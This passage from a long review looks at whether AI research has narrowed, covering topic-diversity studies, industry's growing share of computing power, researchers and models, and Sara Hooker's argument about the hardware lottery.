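Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether surges in a topic can be predicted. They wrote a rule based on how new a topic was, how fast it was growing, how many conferences it had reached and how large it was. They set the rule's thresholds using data up to 2021, then applied it to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. It flagged 71 topics, 19 of which at least tripled by 2025. Thirty topics tripled in all, so the rule missed 11. One of these was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which failed the test for newness because it was already an established keyword. The flagged topics were twice as likely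 to triple as topics chosen at random, but nearly three out of four did not.

### Stable entropy in a collection of popular papers

The main evidence against narrowing comes from *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to summarise new AI papers and give each one two or three topic labels. Over 35 months, from May 2023 to April 2026, the Shannon entropy of the monthly labels stayed near 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common labels, and ranged from 6.9 to 8.6 bits. Du, Huang and colleagues conclude that the research frontier "is broadening, not converging".

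They also report that the five largest topics cover 56.3% of all papers. These are large language models, vision-language models, diffusion models, multimodal language models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and reinforcement learning. The true share is somewhat lower, because they add the topics' percentages together and a paper can fall under more than one topic. Even the lower share is hard to reconcile with 240 effective topics without knowing how they made the labels.

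The language model that assigns topic labels writes them as free text instead of choosing from a fixed list, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" count as two topics. Du and colleagues calculated entropy on these raw labels, but merged synonyms and near-synonyms before calculating the 56%. The entropy of the raw labels equals the entropy of the merged groups plus the average entropy inside each group. If we treat the five percentages as shares of labels and put everything else in a sixth group, the groups account for only 2.3 bits, or about five effective topics. The remaining 5.6 bits must come from variation inside the groups, and about 50 equally common labels per group would be enough to produce them. A field with five or six big themes could therefore have 7.9 bits of entropy.

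Constant entropy doesn't show that research topics broadened. The collection added 259 papers in its first month and 923 in its peak month, October 2025. Larger samples tend to look more diverse, so entropy that stayed level while the monthly sample more than tripled may mean that the underlying distribution became slightly less even. The paper's other argument is that new topics keep appearing, at up to 408 a month, but rewording an existing topic is enough to create a new one.

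The corpus is also narrow. Its 13,388 papers all come from a daily list on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and users vote for papers they like. This is 2 to 3% of what researchers post on arXiv. Papers with unusual combinations of topics get about twice as many votes as conventional ones, so users may favour variety, or they may favour whatever is fashionable. The corpus also begins after ChatGPT came out. If AI research narrowed sharply in early 2023 and then held steady, the entropy would look just as it does.

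One finding in Du and colleagues points towards monoculture, though they do not present it that way. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers mentioned training on human feedback. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned a single newer training method, group relative policy optimisation. Topics in this collection also typically lose half their share within a month of their peak, so the list of topics keeps changing even though many people may be working on the same thing at any given moment.

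### Distances between computer science papers

Arguments about where to draw topic boundaries disappear if one compares papers directly. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, did this with the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including some 440,000 computer science papers from arXiv. They represented each paper by the scientific terms in it and how often each occurs. For two papers with term distributions P and Q, and M the average of the two, the distance is

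d = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

where H is Shannon entropy. This is the *Jensen-Shannon distance*. It is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. The researchers averaged it over 100,000 random pairs of papers for each year. The result resembles a Rao-Stirling index with individual papers in place of topics.

In computer science the average distance between papers fell almost in a straight line, by 0.016 over the decade, while in mathematics and physics it barely changed. Typical distances are around 0.98 because two random papers share almost no vocabulary, so the gap between the average and 1 is more informative than the average itself. If the average was 0.98 halfway through the decade, that gap more than doubled, from about 0.012 to 0.028.

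The decline began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2022, but the evidence for a slowdown is weak. The slowdown meets the study's significance threshold in the main model but not in a variant that weights years by their precision, and there are only three years of data after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that language models did not start the convergence, which they attribute to a discipline that was already concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

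This agrees with the evidence that AI topics moved closer together, but the data cover all of computer science, including cryptography, databases and networks. The average would fall if AI became a larger part of the discipline, even with no narrowing inside AI. For example, if AI went from 30% to 60% of computer science papers, the chance that both papers in a random pair are about AI would go from 9% to 36%. The changes in term rankings fit this explanation. "Deep learning" went from the 152nd most common term to the 31st, and "large language models" from outside the top thousand to 21st.

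Some of the decline may also come from formatting. The same researchers found that diversity in biomedical papers fell after 2022, but the fall largely disappeared when they removed 105 standard phrases about licences, ethics and data. They did not do the same for computer science, where the 15th most common term in 2025 is "neural information processing systems", the name of the NeurIPS conference. Reference lists in computer science papers almost doubled in length over the decade, from 682 words to 1,261, and citing work from the same conferences makes papers on unrelated subjects look more alike than they are.

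### Scientists who use AI

The widely reported figure that AI has narrowed science by 4.63% comes from comparing natural scientists who use AI as a tool with those who don't. The comparison excludes computer science and mathematics, so it is not evidence about the diversity of research on AI.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, which made up 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. They then represented each paper's text as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar papers lie close together, and measured the diameter of the region covered by a batch of papers. The typical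 diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for others. Papers that used AI covered a smaller region in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred sub-fields.

The comparison behind this result rests on 1,000 samples in each field. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) instead gives the basis as a random sample of 10,000 papers, which was the sample used for an illustration.

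Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, but their comparison is between two groups of papers and does not show a fall over time. Adding a small group of closely related papers to a large collection cannot reduce the range of topics it covers. Science would narrow only if researchers gave up other subjects to do the AI work. They have an incentive to move, since scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues also found that AI use follows the availability of data far more than the importance or funding of a topic. That makes a shift towards data-rich subjects plausible, but it does not show how many researchers left other subjects.

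Part of the gap may also come from shared vocabulary and citations. Papers that use neural networks tend to describe them in similar words and cite the same technical work, and the model that assigned the papers their positions was trained on both text and citations. A study of earthquakes and a study of tumours could therefore be placed closer together merely because both use the same kind of network.

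Other studies disagree about the wider effect. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and separated papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it, which a search for AI-related words cannot do. It also found that work using AI is concentrated in fewer topics. But *The dual impact of generative AI on research* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues) found no significant change in the overall variety of topics in 24.3 million publications from 2020 to 2024. The content of the most prominent topics did change, with papers on generative AI taking up a growing share. Bekkerman and colleagues likewise found little sign of a general deterioration after 2022. None of this contradicts the comparison by Hao and colleagues, because a group that makes up less than 1% of papers can be narrow without visibly affecting the rest.

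*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to score higher on measures of originality, depending on how researchers use it. This is compatible with narrowing, because each paper can be original compared with past work while new papers crowd into the same few areas. AI's effect on topic choice may also change as the tools improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists do more incremental research, and only much more capable AI leads them to explore. Most of the data in the *Nature* study come from older machine learning and deep learning, and the study describes its results on generative AI as preliminary.

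The table puts the studies of AI research and computer science first, followed by the studies of AI as a tool in other sciences.

| Study | Period | Corpus | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | Up to August 2020 | About 115,000 AI preprints (first version) | Nine measures of topic diversity | Diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off around 2017 on most measures |
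| Zhou and colleagues | 1990–2021 | 494,311 AI papers from journals and conferences | Gini coefficient of 150 topic shares | Inequality fell until about 2012, then rose |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | 2017–2025 | 80,814 papers from five AI conferences | Keyword counts | "Language model" papers rose from under 3.9% (2022) to 18.8% (2025) |
| Xue and colleagues | 2020–2025 | 104,482 papers from 22 conferences | Paper counts in over 300 topics | Language-model topics grew; translation and graph methods were flat or declining |
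| Du and colleagues | May 2023–April 2026 | 13,388 papers popular on Hugging Face | Entropy of free-text labels | Stable near 7.9 bits, with five merged topics at about 56% of papers |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | 2015–2025 | About 440,000 computer science preprints | Average distance between papers | Fell by 0.016, almost in a straight line |
| Hao and colleagues | 1980–2025 | 41.3 million natural science papers | Diameter covered by AI and non-AI papers | 4.63% smaller for AI papers |
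| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 1960–2024 | 227 million works in 46 fields | Topic concentration of works that use AI and works that don't | Works that use AI are more concentrated |
| Xu and colleagues | 2020–2024 | 24.3 million publications in 26 disciplines | Topic diversity indices | No significant change overall |

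## Industry's share of computing power, data and researchers

AI research concentrated on deep learning, and later on language models, during the same years that technology companies hired much of the field and built up most of its computing power. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how the norms and practices of AI researchers in universities and companies have changed, notes that several earlier studies observed the two trends together. There is very good evidence that companies came to dominate the field's resources, but much less evidence that this caused research to narrow.

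### How far the balance moved

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented AI research's shift towards industry in a 2023 paper in *Science*, which Eastwood summarises in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies were also hiring AI professors away from universities at about eight times the 2006 rate. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as academic ones. Data are harder to count, but companies collect them in the course of their business. In 2020, WhatsApp users sent about 100 billion messages a day.

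As industry's share of resources grew, so did its share of leading results. Companies produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods, companies working alone or with universities held the best score 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020.

Public spending on AI is small by comparison. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about as much as Google's parent company had spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019. This limits the computing power available to universities. At Canada's national computing service for academics, demand for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the service has met only a fifth of it.

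More recent figures show no return to a balance between industry and universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities together made five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compiles the list by hand from models that set records, had historical importance or attracted many citations. A small university model built to test an unusual idea would probably not qualify, so the list is a better measure of who leads than of who does research.

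*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that teams made up entirely of company researchers produced about 81% of large-scale models in 2022. It also notes that some company teams have no more computing power than academics do.

Industry's share is much smaller in other counts. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for company funders in the acknowledgements of about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences.

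| What the study counted | Earlier industry share | Later industry share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| AI patents | 86% (early 2000s) | 95% (late 2010s) | Akcigit and colleagues |
| New AI PhDs taking jobs | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| AI researchers working in the US | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) | Akcigit and colleagues |
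| Conference papers with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| AI papers | 27% (early 2000s) | 32% (late 2010s) | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Conference papers that acknowledge company funding | 4% (2016) | 9% (2022) | Gnewuch and Ruas |

Industry employs about two thirds of AI researchers in the United States and writes about a third of the papers. Akcigit and colleagues count every employer other than a university as industry, including hospitals, so the first figure is somewhat too high for technology companies alone. All the measures of narrowing in the previous sections use published papers. If academics still write most of those papers, companies' own papers can explain only part of the narrowing. The rest would have to come from companies influencing academics or hiring people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

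### Which came first

Companies may have come to dominate the field because it had already turned to deep learning. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest started the boom, came from the University of Toronto. Google hired its three creators the following year. Pay then rose quickly. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021 (in 2015 dollars), while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

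In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves reliably with more data and computing power. After that, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other firms stayed flat.

Companies with the most data and chips will do well at any method that rewards having them, even if they had no part in choosing it. The field had also gathered around neural networks in the early 1990s, long before industry pulled ahead in computing power, so narrowing can happen without corporate dominance.

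None of this rules out that the companies inherited a concentration and then deepened it, which they could have done in several ways.

### The cost of entry

*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) argues that data, computing power and trained scientists now help determine who can take part in the field's top conferences. Besides money, running thousands of chips together takes engineering skill that few university groups have. Thompson told Eastwood that AI lacks the division of labour found in drug development, where universities can afford to identify new targets and companies pay for the trials. A new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which academics do not own and cannot afford to reproduce.

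Industry's share of computing power, data and researchers explains who does AI research better than it explains which topics researchers choose. High costs could narrow the field by limiting academics to small adjustments of models that companies release. They could also broaden it, because people who cannot afford to train large models have a reason to work on something else. Klinger and colleagues found more variety in university research than in company research and thought a lack of equipment might partly explain it, which fits the second possibility.

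The studies here compare universities with industry. The two differ in much besides computing power, so the evidence is only a correlation, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A good test would follow the same university groups before and after they acquired a large cluster of chips.

### Hiring

The best causal evidence is on hiring. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studies about 18,000 authors who first submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2020, and compares those whose papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected. ICLR publishes its reviews of both. To make the groups comparable, the study gives more weight to rejected authors whose referee scores, demographics and job histories were similar to those of accepted authors. Referees disagree a good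 deal about borderline papers, so whether those papers are accepted is partly luck.

Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. This comes close to showing that success in AI research leads these firms to hire people away, but not that their departure changes what the field studies.

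Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to the six firms with researchers who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, those at the firms published 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science than they would have if they had followed the path of the university group. After such declines, a researcher who had split their papers equally between AI and other areas would publish about 61% of them in AI. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce output by about 3,000 papers a year, almost two thirds of them outside AI.

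This would narrow computer science towards AI, which fits the shrinking distances between computer science papers described in the previous section. The effect within AI is less clear. Publications fell in every sub-field, most in core AI and computer vision and least in language research. The smaller loss in language research would shift the remaining work towards it, and Miserocchi and colleagues speculate that firms may be directing effort to the area where their data and computing power matter most. They also suspect that fairness research and theory suffer when researchers move to industry, but leave this to future work.

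Miserocchi and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the comparison. Before they moved, researchers bound for large firms were already publishing more AI papers, and increasing their output faster, than those bound for universities. If they were publishing heavily to attract an offer, their output might have fallen anyway. Akcigit and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing academics who left for industry with academics who changed university, and they found little difference between the two groups' trends before the move. Three years after the move, those who left for industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers and receiving more than six times as many patents. Two quite different datasets therefore support the conclusion that moving to industry greatly reduces how much a researcher publishes.

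Studies agree less about how moving to industry affects the quality of researchers' work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) found that the work of people who moved tended to become less novel and less influential. Miserocchi and colleagues found that movers were less likely to produce any cited work, but that among researchers with at least one citation, movers were more likely to produce AI papers in the top tenth by citations. Firms could produce this pattern by letting staff publish only their best work, without improving anyone's research.

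Companies also hire selectively. Using a model built on nearly seven million papers, *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, published on Schneier on Security, estimates that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. The pull of companies does not fully explain the shift to industry, though. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016) reported that two new computing PhDs were entering industry for each one who stayed in academia, and attributed this more to fewer people choosing academic careers than to more people going to industry.

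### Joint papers and funding

A company can influence academics without hiring them. According to *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel and Rexford, 2019), closer ties with companies affect, among other things, the topics that professors and students pursue and the ability to solve bigger problems than universities could manage alone.

Gnewuch and Ruas tested whether company-funded papers draw on a narrower range of fields. They sorted the works that each paper cites into fields and calculated the share that went to the ten fields most cited by company-funded papers. That share was 77% for company-funded papers, 75% for papers with public or charitable funding, and 72% for papers that acknowledge no funder. They conclude that company-funded work is less diverse. But company-funded papers are only two points above those with public or charitable funding, which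 are three points above those that acknowledge no funder. The method also makes the company-funded share look high, because the ten fields are the ones that company-funded papers cite most.

Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers more than the rest of the field does, but the other two groups favour their own kind even more strongly. On this measure, company-funded papers are the least insular of the three, although the paper's title refers to their "greater insularity".

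Even a large gap would not show that funding changed anyone's topic, since companies presumably choose to fund people who already work on what interests them. Testing for such a change would require observing the same researchers before and after they received the money. Miserocchi and colleagues cite work by Daniel Yue (2024) that suggests professors can keep producing high-quality research while collaborating with industry. That is some reassurance about quality, but little evidence about whether their topics change.

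### The pull of heavily cited work

Academics might also follow companies because company papers are so widely read. Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* summarises an analysis of 60 years of AI publications, which found that company laboratories had overtaken universities as the central hubs of the citation network. Social scientists were less likely to cite AI research by company authors, so the field's most influential research less often reached the people who study AI's effects.

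Klinger and colleagues found that company papers receive more than twice the citations of comparable papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) gives a similar figure, but the figure comes from their work, so it does not confirm the result. In a separate study, Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers without a declared funder.

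Their more striking claim, that 12% of company-funded papers have high impact compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups, is less reliable. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, by its number of papers. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method favours small groups, and the company-funded group is by far the smallest. They also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, based on a correlation of 0.133, but a correlation of that size accounts for less than 2%.

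The mechanism is plausible, particularly where companies set the benchmarks that others try to beat. But many of these citations go to tools such as Meta's PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and shared tools can make neglected topics easier to study.

### Results that companies keep private

When companies stop publishing on a topic, outsiders cannot tell whether they have also stopped working on it, so the published record can narrow even if research as a whole does not. Miserocchi and colleagues think that most of the decline in AI papers by researchers who moved to industry reflects work that firms did not publish, and the rise in patents supports this view. Gnewuch and Ruas report that the share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and they suspect that companies have turned to preprints and their own websites instead.

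The models have also become harder to examine. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models on Stanford HAI's list and made it fully open for four. Outside researchers cannot easily reproduce results or check safety claims without such details.

There is good evidence that companies withhold more than universities do, but none of these studies shows which topics are withheld. Secrecy did not produce the concentration on language models, since Google published the transformer and OpenAI published its early GPT models before the rest of the field followed. Openness may have done more than secrecy to narrow AI research, because researchers can only converge on work they can see.

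### Complementary work and open models

Many researchers regard the two sectors as complementary. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that academic teams were more likely to produce novel work, while industry teams' work had more impact. If so, the field is better off with both than with either alone, and the danger is that one absorbs the other. The finding that researchers' work becomes less novel after they move to industry supports this view, because it suggests that the workplace itself makes a difference. However, some researchers may have had their most original ideas before they were hired.

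Companies also provide things that academics could not make themselves, including free software and *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Stanford HAI reports that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after internet access to a model that the developer runs. A university group that has the weights can examine a capable model's internals, alter it or retrain it without asking permission.

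On some tests, a model's size matters less than it once seemed to. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks. But open models do not help answer questions about the specific systems that companies keep closed, which include most frontier models.

### The claim that universities are captured

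Meredith Whittaker's 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* made a much broader accusation. Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute and later became president of the messaging service Signal, argued that the AI advances of the 2010s owed more to a few companies' data and computing power than to new ideas. Academics who want to work at the front of the field therefore depend on those companies, she argued, which lets the companies shape what the public knows about AI. She doubted that publicly funded computing would help, since governments would probably rent it from the same firms. She compared the companies' influence to the American military's influence over science during the Cold War.

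The Defense Department's research agency paid for much of American AI research in the 1960s and 1970s, largely at a few universities, so the field depended on a dominant funder before industry took that role. This history partly undercuts the idea that AI has lost an earlier independence. Unlike the agency, however, companies compete with universities for staff and sell the resulting technology.

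Gnewuch and Ruas examined papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that 51% acknowledged public or charitable funding, while about 10% acknowledged company funding. With five times as many papers crediting governments and charities as companies, it is hard to argue that companies have bought the field. Thompson shares Whittaker's concern about the concentration of resources, but says that companies' skill at AI research "isn't something to vilify", because it brings cheaper and better products.

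Defenders of the capture claim can answer that acknowledgements miss much of the support companies give, because authors forget to declare funding and companies also provide computing power, data, access to models and the prospect of a job. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. That is a high share for the part of the field most likely to criticise those companies. But counting ties does not show that they changed what the authors wrote. Showing capture would require comparing what researchers with and without such ties study and conclude, ideally following them from before the ties began.

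Researchers can also replace a company's money more easily than access to its models. If a company grant falls through, they can apply to a government or a charity, but if they need to run an experiment on a closed frontier model, they can go only to whoever controls access to it.

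## The hardware lottery

The computers available to researchers affect which ideas work, as well as who can afford to try them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning, which struggled for decades on unsuitable machines, and she suspects that some other good idea may be in the same position now.

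### Why failure proves little

An algorithm can succeed only if people have software to write it in and a machine that runs it fast enough. Hooker compares this to the first line of *Anna Karenina*, because a single problem can also ruin an otherwise happy marriage. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get the parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas, such as stored programs and conditional branching, a century later, when electronic components could run them.

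Researchers seldom control whether the available hardware suits their ideas. Designing a chip takes years and a lot of money, so for decades machine learning researchers adapted their work to existing computers. A good idea could fail just because the hardware it needed did not exist yet.

How much a failure should count against an idea therefore depends on how often good ideas get suitable tools. Suppose that an idea has a probability p of being good. A good idea succeeds if the tools suit it, which happens with probability f, and a bad idea always fails. After a failure, the probability that the idea was good is

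p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good before it is tested, and bad ideas always fail. If the available hardware and software suit 90% of good ideas, a failure lowers that chance to 9%, so it is strong evidence against the idea. If they suit only 20%, the chance is still 44% after a failure. Nobody knows the true percentage for AI research, and the disagreement about Hooker's essay "The Hardware Lottery" is largely about whether it is low. Her definition also allows mediocre ideas to win because they happen to suit the tools, which would make success weaker evidence too.

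### Neural networks before graphics chips

Most components of deep learning existed long before it worked. Hooker writes that backpropagation was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, date from 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989. The field did not widely accept deep networks as a promising direction until about three decades later.

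Hooker blames the delay largely on ordinary processors. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results. For a whole layer of neurons and a batch of examples, this amounts to multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications on 2n² numbers, which is a billion multiplications when n is 1,000. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could do them all at once.

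An ordinary processor, or CPU, suits the opposite kind of work, in which instructions vary and each may depend on the last. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), even a modern CPU has only 8 to 96 cores, which run a few tasks as fast as possible. Numbers must also pass between the processor and a separate memory through a narrow channel, called the *von Neumann bottleneck*. Training a network with many layers on the CPUs of the 1980s and 1990s quickly used up that channel's capacity.

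In a series of essays in the early 1980s, neural network researchers argued that their approach required massive parallelism. But most of the unusual machines that companies and governments built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985 and Japan's fifth-generation computer project, favoured programs based on logic. A few groups made chips for neural networks, including one in 1991, but every revision required custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Neural network research survived partly because a few funders kept supporting it.

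The solution was the graphics chip, or GPU, developed for video games. A GPU has thousands of simple units that perform the same calculation on many pieces of data, which is what drawing a picture made of many pixels requires. In the 2000s, researchers started using these chips to train neural networks, a use the chips' designers had not had in mind. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the GPU's advantage over CPUs at 100 to 1,000 times for training today's language models.

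Hooker illustrates the jump with two experiments. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled images to see whether it would learn to detect faces. They used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment with GPUs. They used three machines, each with two four-core processors and four GPUs. These 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs, more than the two cores and four GPUs Hooker reports, did the work of the 16,000 cores in a couple of days. The best neuron in their network told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing.

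The first program that Coates and colleagues wrote for the main calculation ran at 300 billion operations per second, on chips capable of more than a trillion. To speed it up, they changed the network, grouping neurons into blocks that all looked at the same patch of the image. This turned the calculation into many small matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 890 billion operations per second. They adapted the idea to the chip before they had a result to publish. Other researchers presumably do this routinely, and publication counts do not capture which ideas they altered or dropped.

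Better hardware was also not enough. The same team trained a network about six times larger, but its best neurons were slightly worse at detecting faces, bodies and cats. The team concluded that it had not yet found the algorithms to make use of the extra size.

The 2011 experiment worked on CPUs because Google had enough of them. Testing an idea on unsuitable hardware costs much more, but a rich enough laboratory can sometimes afford it. The hardware lottery is therefore much harsher for university groups than for the companies that dominate computing power.

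### Languages for logic

Hooker extends the argument to software. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI research used symbolic methods, which rely on rules and logic. Until the mid-1990s the field's favoured programming languages were LISP and Prolog, which handle logical expressions well, and AI students had to master at least one. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most people who worked on them used lower-level languages such as C++. They had no obvious language of their own until Matlab in 1992, and good software for deep networks appeared only in the 2000s.

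The case about software is weaker than the one about chips. John McCarthy created LISP in the late 1950s because he wanted a language for symbolic AI, so the idea came before the tool. Software is also much cheaper to make than a chip, and neural network researchers eventually wrote their own. Hooker claims only that the long popularity of symbolic AI is hard to separate from how easily it fitted the available tools. That is plausible, since a new student would have found the symbolic approach easier to start with, but it does little to explain why the approach first became popular.

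### Capsule networks

Her main recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix a flaw in convolutional networks. A convolutional network can recognise an eye wherever it appears in a picture. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (Nair, Doshi and Keselj, 2021) explains that it does this by *pooling*, which shrinks the picture step by step. Pooling loses information about how the parts are arranged, and the network copes badly with rotated objects. A capsule network replaces single neurons with small groups, or capsules, whose joint output describes a part's position and orientation as well as its presence. Each capsule predicts the larger object that its part belongs to. If the predictions from an eye and a mouth agree, the network passes them on to the capsule for a face.

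The calculations for capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, explain why. These chips are fast because engineers have spent years tuning a small set of routines, called *kernels*, for common operations such as an ordinary convolution. Researchers whose new operation matches none of these kernels have two options. They can have a program generate a kernel automatically, but when Barham and Isard tested this on an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching still produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. Or they can build the operation out of existing kernels. For capsules this was the fastest method, but it copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than necessary. Barham and Isard call the drop in speed a "performance cliff".

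The penalty was partly due to software. Their proposed remedies are all better programming languages and compilers (the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip), and others have found ways to reduce it. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), a student project at Princeton, Nair and Jiang made training 2.2 times faster with automatically generated kernels. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) shows that the main operation can be rewritten as many small matrix multiplications plus a step that combines them, much as Coates and colleagues had done with their network. So the chips could run capsules faster, but someone had to do the extra work, whereas tuned kernels were already available for ordinary networks.

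None of this shows that capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones on equal terms, and Hooker doesn't claim that they would have. Transformers, which consist largely of matrix multiplications, have since replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. Their success could be due to a better design or to a better fit with the available hardware.

### The price of a new chip

Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. For about four decades, manufacturers could double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (a trend called Moore's law). General-purpose chips soon caught up with any chip made for a single purpose, and ordinary programs of every kind ran faster each year without any effort from their authors. As Moore's law slowed, companies turned to chips for particular tasks, the most profitable of which was running neural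 networks. On that task, Google's first specialised chip did 30 to 80 times more operations per unit of energy, according to *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025).

According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. She cites an estimate by Google's Jeff Dean that a chip pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. There is no guarantee of that for an unfamiliar method, which needs the chip to attract users but needs users before anyone will pay for the chip. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) applies the same threshold to the chips behind image generators. It mentions two 2016 designs, ISAAC and PRIME, that were meant to get around the memory bottleneck by computing inside the memory. Both were research projects, while GPUs went through many generations.

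The effect on a rival method is easy to calculate. The time that a computation takes is

T = W / (P × u)

where W is the number of operations, P is the chip's maximum speed and u is the fraction of that speed that the method reaches. Suppose that a new method needs only a tenth of the operations of the standard one, but reaches 1% of the chip's maximum speed while the standard method reaches 50%. The new method takes five times as long. In a paper that reported only running times it would look like a failure, even though it does ten times less arithmetic.

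Software also protects the leading chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the dominance of GPUs mainly to Nvidia's CUDA programming system and the libraries built around it. Nvidia stays dominant even over rivals whose chips have equal or better specifications. If well-funded rivals with good chips have trouble competing, a researcher with an unusual algorithm is unlikely to do better.

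### Luck or merit

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. This is the main weakness of the argument, because all her cases are ideas that later proved sound or whose merit is still unsettled. They omit ideas that failed on bad hardware and would have failed on good hardware too. If such ideas are common, the lesson of the neural network story is much narrower than it seems.

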